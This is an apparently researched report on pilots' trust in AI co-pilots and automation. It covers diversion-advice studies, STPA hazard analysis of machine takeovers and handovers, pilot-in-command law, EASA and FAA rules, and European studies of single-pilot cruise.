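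Participants also wore eye trackers. They looked at the control station just as much when avoidance was automatic, which gave no sign that they were leaving more to the machine. The researchers want a future version to use physiological sensors to estimate how engaged a person is and adjust how the aircraft flies. Such sensors would need careful testing against people's decisions, because a racing heart may indicate distrust but can also result from a hard turn.

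The study's participants were not pilots, which is its biggest limitation for questions about cockpits. Trained pilots might have noticed the failures sooner, since they practise checking instruments and taking over. But years of flying with reliable autopilots could also have made them slower to suspect that one had failed.

### A recommendation that misled professional pilots

In the diversion study by Zhang and colleagues, professional pilots followed flawed advice. In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The software recommended Hanover, which seemed sensible at first, but it did not account for the many other Hamburg-bound flights that would also divert there. Six of the eight pilots who received only recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight who had neither recommendations nor hints.

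The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02 in a one-sided test), but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.92 to 39. Three of the pilots who received only recommendations set them aside to reason for themselves, and two of them thought of the traffic.

Weaker forms of advice may also have influenced pilots. Four of the eight pilots who saw hints about each airport's limitations but no recommendations made the same mistake, as did three of the eight who saw both. Neither result differed significantly from that of the group with no advice. The software had marked slightly wet runways at other airports in red, and some pilots found the red hard to ignore even though they judged the runways safe.

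The software ranked airports with a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, not with a learned model, but the formula had so many criteria that pilots could not easily work out why one airport outranked another. The researchers began with a scenario in which the software's advice was good, to establish the pilots' trust. Real systems would establish trust by being right most of the time, so a pilot may receive hundreds of good recommendations before the first bad one.

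### Does explanation help?

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, argues that no amount of theoretical training will let pilots understand the calculations of some AI systems. An explanation gives pilots something to check, when they could otherwise only take the system's advice on trust or reject it.

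People often don't check a system's advice, even when it comes with an explanation. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which explanations led people, including experts, to trust advice blindly. Other research found that explanations can reduce over-reliance under certain conditions, though these may be uncommon in practice. Showing the system's confidence has worked better, provided that confidence is accurate. A system that reports 95% confidence when it is wrong will probably mislead a pilot more than one that gives no confidence figure.

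The Hamburg scenario suggests that an explanation can fail even when it covers everything the software considered. The software's table showed which criteria each airport met, and the researchers had told the pilots that the software considered nothing outside the table. The explanation was accurate, but it directed the pilots' attention to the listed factors when the important one was missing.

Pilots seem to want to know about these limits more than about the algorithm. In the interviews, 17 of the 32 wondered what the figures included, such as whether the fuel estimate allowed for final reserves. Only three asked why the system had made a particular recommendation. A "traffic not considered" note beside Hanover might therefore help more than a detailed account of the scoring, though the study did not test such a note.

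Another remedy is to make pilots decide before they see the recommendation. Zhang and colleagues report that this reduces over-reliance in other settings but makes systems less pleasant to use. Some of the pilots in their study suggested it. One compared it to a captain who keeps his own preference quiet so that the first officer can give an independent opinion. This would work for choosing an airport with an hour to spare. But when the aircraft is ten seconds from hitting the ground, the AI co-pilot has to give its warning first, and the pilot has to rely on what he learned about the system beforehand.

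### After the machine makes a mistake

A single mistake should not always make a pilot trust a machine much less. If a pilot has seen a system fail once in 100 encounters, and that failure came in one of only five encounters with heavy traffic, the system has failed 1% of the time overall but 20% of the time in heavy traffic. The pilot has good reason to trust it less in heavy traffic, though not much less elsewhere.

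Some evidence suggests that experienced pilots make this kind of distinction. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports that a bad experience with one unreliable drone did not significantly lower fighter pilots' trust in the others. Giving the drones different types of names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no clear difference. One of the researchers warned that the study needs to be repeated in other settings.

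An AI co-pilot could be harder to judge because one system would perform many tasks under one name. A pilot who heard it misinterpret a controller might reasonably wonder whether it would also misread a runway. Whether the first error makes the second more likely depends on whether the two functions share software, which the pilot may not know.

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) is a case study that observes pilots over a whole flight-test programme, using an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. It is better suited to suggesting how pilots' trust in the machine changes than to showing how often they trust it too much.

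### What pilots' associations ask for

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) set out their conditions for trusting AI in a joint paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. The paper is a policy position and does not measure what pilots do.

The associations say an AI system should offer several options, show how it selected them and state its confidence in each. They want the pilot to choose among the options, start any action and be able to override any automation that acts on the system's output. They also want AI to meet the same certification standards as other aircraft systems, which they say rules out "black boxes" whose decisions no one can trace. They think trust should come from certification, training and an accurate understanding of the system's limits, and they object to regulators or companies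 promoting it as a "branding exercise".

This objection is sound, because a campaign that raised pilots' trust without improving the machine would make their trust less accurate. The evidence for offering several options is more mixed. The software in the Hamburg scenario recommended up to three airports and showed which criteria they met, but nine of the 16 pilots who saw its recommendations still missed the traffic. A rule that the pilot must start every action also fails when the pilot is unconscious. The associations have an interest in keeping pilots in charge, but this doesn't make their technical objections wrong.

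They are also wary of eye tracking, heart-rate monitoring and brain recordings. They accept that these could improve safety but insist that participation be voluntary and that employers not use the data to punish pilots. If researchers ignored these concerns, only the pilots most comfortable with technology might volunteer, which would bias any measurement of trust.

### Why these findings don't settle trust in emergencies

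F-16 pilots could base their trust in Auto GCAS on test flights and on colleagues it had saved. Pilots have much less evidence about emergency takeovers. Emergency Autoland has one recorded activation in a real emergency, and the pilots on that flight were conscious.

If a machine succeeds in all of *n* independent rescues, the highest failure rate still consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is

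1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

After one success and no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on a system's failure rate is 95%. After 13 successes in a row, it is still 21%, and it takes 299 to bring it down to 1%. A list of saves provides less assurance than this if it leaves out the failures. Tests can supply many more examples, but only of emergencies that engineers thought to test.

A pilot's trust also matters at different times in different emergencies. If he is unconscious, his trust has no effect until he wakes, although it may have determined whether he left the system on. If he is conscious and the machine overrides him, he has to judge it while startled. The EUROCONTROL paper says a sudden event can disrupt a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds, which is half the time available in the Jacksonville example. A questionnaire he filled in calmly the week before may poorly predict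 what he will do then.

Trust in Auto GCAS may not carry over to an AI co-pilot that overrules a pilot's judgement. Developers designed Auto GCAS to act only when a pilot would want to pull up anyway, so pilots seldom have reason to disagree with it. They would have good reason to disagree with an AI co-pilot that stopped a descent they believed was correct.

Researchers could study this by having a simulated AI co-pilot take over without notice, rightly in some flights and wrongly in others, and counting how many pilots respond correctly. But each pilot can be fully surprised only once. If 20 fit pilots each faced one false takeover and all cancelled it in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. To show that the rate is no more than 1%, researchers would need to test 299 pilots with no failures.

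## How does trust change what counts as a hazard?

Suppose an AI co-pilot stops a dangerous descent, levels the aircraft off and returns control to the pilot, as designed. The pilot misses the handover message and thinks the AI is still flying, so nobody is flying the aircraft even though nothing has broken.

Experiments on trust can show how often pilots make this kind of mistake. Designers need to find such mistakes earlier, while the design is still cheap to change. Many of their methods are meant to find parts that could break, so they tend to miss cases in which every part works but the pilot misreads the machine.

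### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In a failure-based analysis, engineers divide a system into parts, ask how each part could fail, and combine the probabilities of those failures. Leveson and Thomas (2018) point out in the *STPA Handbook* that this works only if the parts behave the same way together as they do alone.

Pilots' trust in an AI co-pilot can make flying more dangerous, even if the machine performs as well as expected. Suppose pilots without an AI co-pilot fail to correct 1% of dangerous descents, and the machine would fail to stop 10% of the ones they miss. Together they should miss 0.1%. But if pilots come to rely on the machine and fail to correct 20% of dangerous descents themselves, the two together will miss 2%, twice as many as the pilots did alone. With these figures, adding the machine makes flying safer only if pilots miss fewer than 10% of dangerous descents.

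Leveson and Thomas describe a system that worked as designed and still contributed to an accident, which they blame on the design rather than the failure of a part. A Tupolev landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, so the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. Thrust reversers redirect engine thrust to slow the aircraft, and the software was meant to stop pilots from using them in flight, so it did not let them deploy. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

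A system can also be unreliable without being unsafe, as slides from 2018 by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, point out. A reading light that keeps failing, for example, is a nuisance. The lock on the Tupolev's reversers, by contrast, worked as its designers had specified, and the problem was in the specification itself.

### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. Analysts use it to identify hazards from broken parts and also situations where an action by a working controller, whether a person or a machine, would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas explain the method with an airliner's automatic wheel brakes.

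The analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or damage to the aircraft. They then list the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Slowing down too little after landing is a hazard, even though it would cause no harm on a very long runway. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, in this case that the aircraft must slow down at a certain rate.

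Next the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who can command what and what information comes back. The pilots command the brake controller, which commands the brakes and receives wheel speed readings. An arrow means only that a command can be sent, not that it will be obeyed.

The analysts then list unsafe control actions. A controller may fail to give a necessary command, give an unsafe one, give a command too early, too late or out of order, or end it too soon or continue it too long. Each entry must state the circumstances, because braking is appropriate after landing but dangerous during take-off. An entry stays on the list even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard might not work.

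Finally, they write causal scenarios that explain why a controller might act unsafely, or why a correct command might have no effect. The controller may have broken, it may follow bad rules, or another controller may have sent it a bad command. It may also have a false picture of the situation, which Leveson and Thomas call a flaw in its process model, or beliefs. For example, the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working. If the brake controller took this to mean the aircraft had stopped, it would not brake, even though the aircraft was still rolling.

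Trust enters the analysis because a controller can also hold beliefs about another controller. Thomas (2020) describes a landing accident that matches Asiana flight 214. The aircraft sank below its approach path, and the pilot raised the nose to slow the descent. The autothrottle did not activate to add thrust, so the engines stayed at idle. The crew tried to abandon the landing, but the aircraft hit a sea wall. Raising the nose would have been much safer if the autothrottle had been maintaining the speed.

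### The landing-gear study

Alves and colleagues applied STPA to an AI co-pilot that lowers the landing gear. In a two-pilot crew, the pilot monitoring usually does this after checking the aircraft's condition, the clearance to land and the pilot flying's instructions. The analysis was a demonstration and was not meant to be exhaustive.

The same hazard can lead to very different losses, depending on what the pilots know. For example, if the landing gear is not down before touchdown and the pilots don't know, the aircraft could crash or catch fire. If they notice, they can abandon the landing, which causes delay and expense.

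Alves and colleagues drew the control structure on two levels. The lower level showed the pilot and the AI co-pilot with the sensors, the actuators and the equipment they control, and the upper level showed the organisations that operate aircraft and train pilots. The pilot and the AI co-pilot deliberately had separate connections on both levels. To lower the gear, a pilot uses a physical control, while the AI co-pilot sends a message over a data network. Pilots learn procedures in training, but engineers might load them into the AI co-pilot. Because the connections are separate, the pilot and the AI co-pilot can receive inconsistent information and respond differently to the same situation.

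Alves and colleagues traced the possible causes of one unsafe action, in which the AI co-pilot does not command the landing gear down before the aircraft touches the runway. The system has learned to lower the gear only under certain conditions, including particular sensor readings, and a failed sensor may make it appear that those conditions are never met. A deeper cause may be that engineers did not properly test the sensor's reliability or did not train the AI co-pilot to handle its failure. A search for broken parts would find the sensor but could easily miss the gap in training.

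Alves and colleagues concluded that STPA was the most suitable method for such systems, but that it needed extensions. Its standard examples had a single automated controller and gave little guidance on the components inside it. The researchers wanted analysts to write down what each part of the system assumes about the others. They also wanted more of the analysis to be automated, because the results depended heavily on the analyst's skill and a real aircraft could have hundreds of components to check.

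Alves and colleagues' most relevant criticism of STPA concerned systems with two intelligent controllers. Suppose the pilot operates the gear by hand because he suspects a sensor has failed. The AI co-pilot should ask him why instead of sending the opposite command, but if he is incapacitated or malicious, it should override him. STPA gave analysts no guidance on adding the sequence of events that would distinguish these cases, so Alves and colleagues proposed combining it with simulations.

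The later *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a formal structure for scenarios, partly to help beginners and partly to reveal gaps. This structure should make the results depend less on the analyst, although analysts still have to know enough about pilots to fill it in. Analysts have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026).

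Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. This is a strong claim from the method's developers, and their handbook gives no figures to support it. A more modest reason to use STPA here is that analysts using it explicitly examine a controller's beliefs, which a list of broken parts leaves out.

### When the machine takes control

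The worked example below is original to this report. It applies STPA to one action, "machine takes control", on an aircraft like the one at Jacksonville, 1,000 feet above flat ground and descending at 1,500 feet a minute. The hazards are that the aircraft comes too close to the ground or another aircraft, and that nobody is controlling it. The pilot is able to fly and can cancel a takeover.

| Unsafe action | Actual situation | Belief that makes it worse | Belief that limits the harm |
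|---|---|---|---|
| Machine does not take control when needed | The pilot has misread his altitude | "It would have stopped me if I were too low" | "It may not step in", so he checks his altitude |
| Machine takes control when not needed | The pilot is on a safe approach and the machine's altitude data are wrong | "It must have seen something I missed" | "Its altitude is wrong", so he cancels |
| Machine takes control too early | The pilot is about to level off himself | "It's faulty", so he switches it off for the rest of the flight | "It acts early near the ground", so he lets it finish |
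| Machine takes control too late | Almost no height is left | "It will act any second", so he waits | "I can't count on it", so he is already climbing |
| Machine ends control too soon | The aircraft is level, but the pilot isn't flying yet | "It's still flying" | "I have control" |
| Machine holds control too long | The pilot is ready to fly and must avoid another aircraft | "I have control", so he thinks the stick has failed | "It still has control", so he cancels |

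No single level of trust in the machine protects the pilot in every case. Assuming that the machine has noticed something he missed is sensible when he has misread his altitude, but could kill him when the machine has misread it. He needs to know which of them is wrong, and a general instruction to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, won't help him find out.

How the pilot interprets the machine's inaction also depends on when he expects it to act. This aircraft needs only about 40 feet to level off, so the machine could wait until the aircraft was very low. If the pilot expects it to act at 500 feet and notices nothing at 400, he may conclude that his descent is safe or that the machine has failed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that errors of timing and duration could be especially hard to overcome, because humans and AI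 can act at different speeds.

The danger of returning control too soon is the easiest to miss. Suppose the machine levels the aircraft off at 500 feet and returns control while the pilot is still looking at a chart. If the aircraft then sinks at 500 feet a minute, it will reach the ground in one minute. The software, display and controls all work, and the pilot is fit and competent. He would fly the aircraft if he knew he had to.

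Even a small rate of misunderstanding could matter. If the machine takes control once in 10,000 flight hours and 1% of pilots misunderstand the return of control, an aircraft will have nobody flying it once in a million hours. If one in 100 of those cases ends in a crash, the rate is one crash in 100 million hours. That is ten times the usual limit for a catastrophic failure, and a count of component failures would include none of these crashes. Designers can identify this scenario with STPA, but they would need tests with pilots to find out whether the true figure is 1%.

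### What the machine takes for granted about the pilot

Designers also build trust in the pilot into the machine's software, which acts on assumptions about him whether or not they write those assumptions down.

Trusting a pilot with control means assuming that he is fit, informed and well-meaning. Software that returns control whenever he presses a button relies on his being fit, but a hypoxic pilot can press a button too. If he comes back to the flight deck and orders a descent, software that obeys relies on his knowing about any instruction to climb. The Germanwings autopilot, which was conventional automation, relied on the pilot meaning well. It accepted a target altitude of 100 feet in mid-cruise because nothing in its design allowed for a pilot who wanted to crash. Schmid and Stanton's 2019 study of pilot homicide-suicide used STPA to look for deliberately harmful actions of this kind.

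Reversing these assumptions wouldn't make the aircraft safe, because software that treated every pilot as unfit until he proved otherwise would produce a great many false takeovers. In STPA, the analyst instead asks what feedback the controller has to support each assumption. A pilot's response to a prompt gives some evidence that he is conscious, and asking him to repeat a clearance shows whether he has heard it. The machine can measure almost nothing that shows he means well. Designers who assume good intent should therefore say so openly and not expect another sensor to confirm it.

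A pilot's trust in the machine can also make its assumptions about the pilot wrong. Because the King Air crew relied on Emergency Autoland, for example, the system kept operating as if they were incapacitated.

### Two versions of one procedure

The pilot and the machine can also disagree because only one of them has the latest version of a procedure, in which case each is correctly following the version it has.

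If the pilot is more up to date than the machine, Alves and colleagues expect him to understand the cause of the conflict and override the machine. It is harder when the machine is more up to date, because the software would have to detect that he is following an old manual. Otherwise it might classify his actions as mistakes, or even as signs that he is unfit. Its next step should depend on why the procedure changed. If the revision only saves fuel, the machine can follow the older version with little loss. If it corrects a safety problem, the machine has to notify the pilot of the change, and he has to trust that the machine's version is the newer one.

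A mismatch can also leave a job undone without alerting the pilot, as an open disagreement would. Suppose a revision moves the job of resetting the altimeters from the pilot to the machine. If the pilot has read the revision but the machine still has the old version, each will leave the job to the other, which could cause an altitude error like the Q400 crew's. If the machine has the new version and the pilot has the old one, both will try to reset the altimeters, which is usually harmless.

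Comparing version numbers before departure would catch both mismatches. This is much easier than building software to infer from a pilot's behaviour which manual he last read.

### Tracing misuse and disuse early in design

Whereas STPA starts from commands, *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) starts from the points where a person and a machine exchange information. "Left shifting" means doing the analysis earlier in a project.

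The analyst first draws the person's and the machine's activities side by side, as two loops of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, which may run at very different speeds. The analyst then marks each point where one loop sends something to the other, and uses general checklists to look for what could go wrong there. One checklist covers whether the person uses the machine's output as its designer intended, or misuses, abuses or disuses it. Another covers the output itself, including its accuracy, how much it changes when the input changes slightly, and how well it holds up in unusual conditions. The analyst rewrites each general failure to fit the system, then traces its causes and effects through the diagram.

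Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with an invented AI assistant that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. The example is based on an incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. In the invented case, the controller can't understand the assistant's recommendation in time to use it. If this keeps happening, he may start to ignore the assistant (disuse) or follow its recommendations without understanding them (misuse). The analysts trace the problem to data from unusual conditions, and to small changes in the data that keep altering the recommended order.

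The same fault in the machine can therefore cause both too much trust and too little. Training that simply encouraged controllers to rely on the assistant might reduce disuse but would probably increase misuse. Making the recommendations steadier and easier to understand would help with both.

The same could happen with a takeover warning that flickers on and off near its threshold. One pilot might learn to ignore it, while another might obey each flicker. Larwood and colleagues suggest hysteresis, a standard remedy for unstable signals that uses separate thresholds for switching on and off. For example, a warning could come on when the estimated danger rises above 55% and go off only when it falls below 45%.

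The method's main advantage over a single list of failures is that it follows the effects of repeated experience. But Larwood and colleagues did not test it on a real system or compare it with other methods, and they offer no fixed procedure for the tracing. It may also miss a message that the designers forgot to include, since it has no arrow on the diagram. STPA is better at finding such omissions because it involves identifying the feedback each controller needs. Larwood and colleagues present their method as an addition to established safety analysis, which seems the right use for it.

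### Is trust itself a hazard?

By the handbook's definitions, trust is not a hazard, because a hazard must be a state of the whole system that designers always want to prevent. Leveson and Thomas class "operator is distracted" as a possible cause of a hazard because it describes only one part of the system, and a pilot's excessive trust belongs in the same category. Designers also would not want to prevent trust altogether. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* argues that pilots must come to trust an AI assistant or they will reject its advice, which would include its good advice.

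This distinction affects what engineers build. If they listed excessive trust as a hazard, inverting it would give the constraint "the pilot must not trust the machine too much", which nobody can design into an aircraft. Inverting the hazard "nobody is controlling the aircraft" gives the constraint that someone must be in control at all times, which a safe-flight monitor can check. Engineers can then treat the pilot's mistaken belief as a cause and look for ways to prevent it or limit its effects.

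Leveson and Thomas, however, want the description of each unsafe action to state the true situation, and they list a controller's mistaken beliefs among the causes. When a pilot wrongly thinks the machine is still flying, his belief causes his own failure to fly. The same belief is also part of the machine's true situation, because it makes returning control unsafe, so the analysis should record it under both the pilot's action and the machine's. An analyst who records it only as the pilot's error will probably recommend more training, when the machine could have checked that he was flying before it gave up control.

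Classing trust as a cause can also hide how much depends on it. Excessive trust makes matters worse in four of the six rows of the takeover table, but an analyst working row by row might treat these as four small problems. Engineers should give trust the same special attention they already give a power supply that feeds several instruments, because one fault there can disable them all.

Trust can also affect what people call dangerous. Alves and colleagues accept that landing US Airways flight 1549 on the Hudson was the safest choice, but question how far people would let an AI co-pilot depart from procedures. People might see the descent towards the river as skill if a captain flew it, but as a malfunction if an AI did. Hazard analysts should assess both by the same standard, based on whether the aircraft can reach a runway and what will happen if it can't.

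### Requirements and tests

The machine must not give up control until the pilot is flying. Engineers could test this by trying to return control to pilots who are reading a chart, have missed the handover message, or expect the machine to land. In each case, the machine should keep flying until the pilot confirms that he has control and moves the stick deliberately. The exception is a failing machine, which has to hand over at once and so needs an alarm the pilot can't easily miss.

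The machine's assumptions also need testing. Engineers could give some pilots an outdated procedure, or send an instruction while a pilot is away from his seat, and check whether the software detects this. They could also test how it responds to silence, which may mean that a pilot agrees, is busy or has collapsed.

Engineers should test the system with pilots who are new to it, then repeat the tests with pilots who have used it for months, because trust changes with experience. Alves and colleagues warn that if engineers treat a false alarm as nearly harmless because the pilot can override it, pilots may stop heeding real ones. A warning that works well in the first week could be much less effective after a year of false alarms. If the system's takeovers are always right, pilots may stop checking them. Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how often people accept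 a machine's recommendations, which could show when to test again.

General lists of requirements can also help. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* has 165 of them in eight areas, and researchers have applied the list to two cockpit prototypes and one control tower prototype. But designers still need to connect each requirement to a hazard, or they can't tell which ones matter most during a takeover. A useful model is the constraint in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that any AI system's safeguards and oversight must at least match its actual capabilities and autonomy. This makes calibration a property of the design that engineers can check, so it doesn't depend entirely on the user's attitude.

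Some constraints will still conflict. The takeover table implies that the machine must take control when the pilot can't fly safely and must not take control when the pilot can, but with real sensors it can't always satisfy both constraints. STPA uses the worst case for each action and doesn't account for how likely the cases are, so designers have to calculate a takeover threshold separately.

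## Who has the final say under the rules, and who answers for the outcome?

Designers can calculate a threshold for taking control from a pilot, but the law may not let an AI co-pilot act on it. Aviation law gives one person, the pilot in command, both final authority over the flight and responsibility for it. An AI co-pilot that could overrule the pilot would have some of that authority, and it isn't clear who would take on the responsibility that goes with it.

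### The pilot in command

In the United States, section 91.3 of the Federal Aviation Regulations makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and "the final authority" on it. In an emergency requiring immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The FAA can ask for a written report on the deviation.

Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind common international aviation standards, gives the pilot in command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command". European law uses the same words. The annex also makes the pilot in command responsible for obeying the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not", which covers a captain who lets the first officer or the autopilot fly.

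These rules do not allow for a machine in command. US law defines the pilot in command as "the person who" has final authority and responsibility. If engineers built an AI co-pilot that won every disagreement with the pilot, the pilot would still be the final authority in law but would no longer have the final say over the aircraft.

### What the pilot must be able to switch off

Section 25.1329 of the US design standards for large aeroplanes, which Europe's standards closely follow, requires "quick disengagement controls" for the autopilot on each pilot's control wheel or equivalent, so that pilots can disconnect it without taking their hands off the controls. Disconnecting must not jolt the aircraft, and it must set off a light and a sound that the crew can't confuse with other warnings. Designers must also assess what would happen if these controls failed.

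A pilot may also push or pull against the autopilot without pressing the button, and the autopilot must not then "create a potential hazard". Such a conflict preceded the crash of China Airlines flight 140 in 1994. As the Airbus A300 approached Nagoya, the first officer accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. He pushed the nose down to continue the approach, while the autopilot, which was conventional automation, moved the stabiliser to raise it. The crew disconnected the autopilot but left the stabiliser close to its nose-up limit. The aircraft then pitched up and stalled, and 264 people died.

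The disconnect requirement applies to autopilots, not to every system that can overrule a pilot. When an Airbus pilot presses the disconnect button, envelope protection keeps working because it is part of the flight control system. The FAA approved it through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that the standard rules don't cover. For example, its conditions for Airbus's load limits have required the system to let pilots reach at least 2.5 g with the flaps retracted. The standard rules require an airliner's structure to withstand that load, so the computers block only harsher manoeuvres.

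Such a limit can be reconciled with the pilot's final authority. The law lets him decide where the aircraft goes and whether it lands, but it has never guaranteed that the aircraft will follow every movement of the stick. This reading is harder to defend when a machine limits where he can go as well as how sharply he can turn. An AI co-pilot that prevented him from descending would be making a decision the law assigns to him.

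Whether pilots can switch off an AI co-pilot could therefore depend on how regulators classify it. If regulators treat it as an autopilot, the pilots must have a button to disconnect it. If they treat it as part of the flight control system, they could write special conditions for one that the pilots can't disconnect.

### How Europe classifies AI by authority

EASA (2026) set out four levels of AI in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The cockpit examples below are illustrative and do not come from EASA.

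| Level | What the AI does | What the person does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Does not deal with it directly | Sorting recorded flight data |
| 1 | Supplies information or helps with a decision | Decides and acts | Comparing airports for a diversion |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically | Oversees it | Lowering the landing gear |
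| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | May be remote or absent | Landing after the pilot collapses |

EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that its proposed rules classify systems by their level of authority, with their effect on safety as an additional criterion. A system that only gives advice might therefore still need thorough testing if following bad advice could cause a crash.

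Most proposals for shared flight belong in Level 2, which doesn't fully settle who has the final say. EASA's 2024 guidance divides this level into cooperation and collaboration. A cooperating system carries out tasks that a person assigned to it in advance, and the person keeps full authority. A collaborating system can reassign tasks with the person during the flight, and the person has only partial authority. Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA Discusses Autonomous Operations in New Artificial Intelligence Paper* describes an example from the guidance in which the crew can override and disconnect the system at any time. Level 2 therefore allows a full pilot override but doesn't guarantee one.

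Europe had not adopted detailed rules for AI in aircraft by September 2026. EASA published a first proposal in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, and sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A planned second proposal would apply those standards to particular areas of aviation.

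Work on Level 3 is at an earlier stage. EASA (2026) released draft guidance that covers it for the first time in June 2026, and took comments until 12 August. Meanwhile, manufacturers can seek approval because EASA already applies its earlier guidance to certification projects through special conditions.

None of this settles who answers for a machine's decision. EASA's conference paper suggests that regulators ask applicants who remains responsible under advanced automation, but doesn't answer the question. It also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person's role must be realistic in abnormal conditions too.

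### The American approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Engineers can test a learned system before anyone flies with it, but a learning system may change after they test it. The FAA plans to start with lower-risk uses and to rely on existing safety requirements where it can. As of late 2026, it does not appear to have proposed general rules for AI in aircraft comparable to Europe's.

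The US Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, has a 2026 policy on how its own staff use AI. The policy expressly excludes systems used or developed by the companies the department regulates, so it doesn't fill this gap (DOT, 2026).

The FAA's roadmap also advises against personifying AI. On this view, an AI co-pilot is equipment, and responsibility stays with people and organisations. This is a sound starting point, because fines and lost licences don't deter software. But it leaves open whether the pilot, the airline or the manufacturer should answer for what the equipment does.

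### Can one pilot fly the cruise alone?

An AI co-pilot can't replace an airline's second pilot today, even for part of a flight. US airlines must fly with at least two pilots. Europe requires two for commercial flights on any jet and on other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, explain that Europe's design standards for large aeroplanes require a crew large enough for safe operation, taking account of workload and access to the controls. The two-pilot minimum comes from the operating rules, largely because a crash would kill so many people. US accident data from 1980 to 1989 support the requirement. On scheduled airline flights, another pilot recovered the aircraft after all 51 recorded incapacitations. On charter and similar flights, 32 incapacitations led to 32 deaths,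 all on flights with a single pilot.

The European study that ended in June 2025 focused on a smaller change, in which two pilots would take turns sleeping during the cruise, leaving the other to fly alone for up to two and a half hours. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) asked whether this could be as safe as keeping both on duty. The project's researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They then compared what one pilot and two pilots could do in events such as an engine failure or a fuel leak.

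Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) describe the experiment on decisions in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*. In September 2024, nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The captain left to rest, and the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, had to decide when to call the captain back. Captains returned within a few minutes, but they could only watch and be briefed until 15 minutes after the call, because people who have just woken think less clearly.

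In one scenario, a passenger fell ill off Portugal on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. He lost consciousness, improved, and then had a heart attack. Four pilots called the captain after the first or second report from the cabin, while five waited until they had to divert. One of them chose Lisbon, overlooking a notice that strong winds had closed the airport. He found the mistake only when he reviewed the decision with the captain.

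In the other scenario, one hydraulic system overheated over the North Atlantic, and another lost fluid as the captain returned. Pilots rated the mental demand of flying alone at a median of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 for the medical scenario, but individual ratings ranged from 0 to 10. One pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure, and noticed only because the disconnection set off another warning.

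On eight of the 18 flights, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty, and in four of those cases the crew later changed it. The change was not always an improvement. Three crews left the thrust reversers, which still worked, out of their landing calculations. This ruled out every nearby airport and made London the closest option, adding about an hour to the flight of an aircraft that had lost two hydraulic systems.

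Captains found it hard to stay out of these decisions, and on 11 of the 18 flights they began to help before their 15 minutes were up. They said they would always want a part in choosing where to divert, because they were responsible for the flight. One first officer said that a diversion wasn't his decision, but that 15 minutes was a long time to wait. Under command law, a captain is responsible for a colleague's choice even while asleep, and a pilot might similarly be responsible for a choice made by a machine.

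The experiment is better at revealing problems than at showing how common they are. It used only nine crews, and the captains waited awake in a briefing room or coffee bar. No crew flew the same scenarios with both pilots on duty throughout, so the results can't show how much worse one pilot does than two. Pilots also said the hydraulic failure would have been much harder to handle on older Airbus models, which have less robust automation.

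Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that flying with one pilot in the cruise is as safe as flying with two. Existing equipment detects incapacitation more slowly and less accurately than a second pilot does, and the researchers found nothing that fully replaced the second pilot's cross-checks. A pilot woken in an emergency may need up to 35 minutes to think clearly. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure, a sleeping pilot would have to wake up and put on an oxygen mask within seconds.

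Flying alone was also tiring. In the project's other experiment, in an A320 simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Toilet breaks are another serious obstacle, because healthy pilots use the toilet slightly less often than every two hours and a pilot alone at the controls can't leave them.

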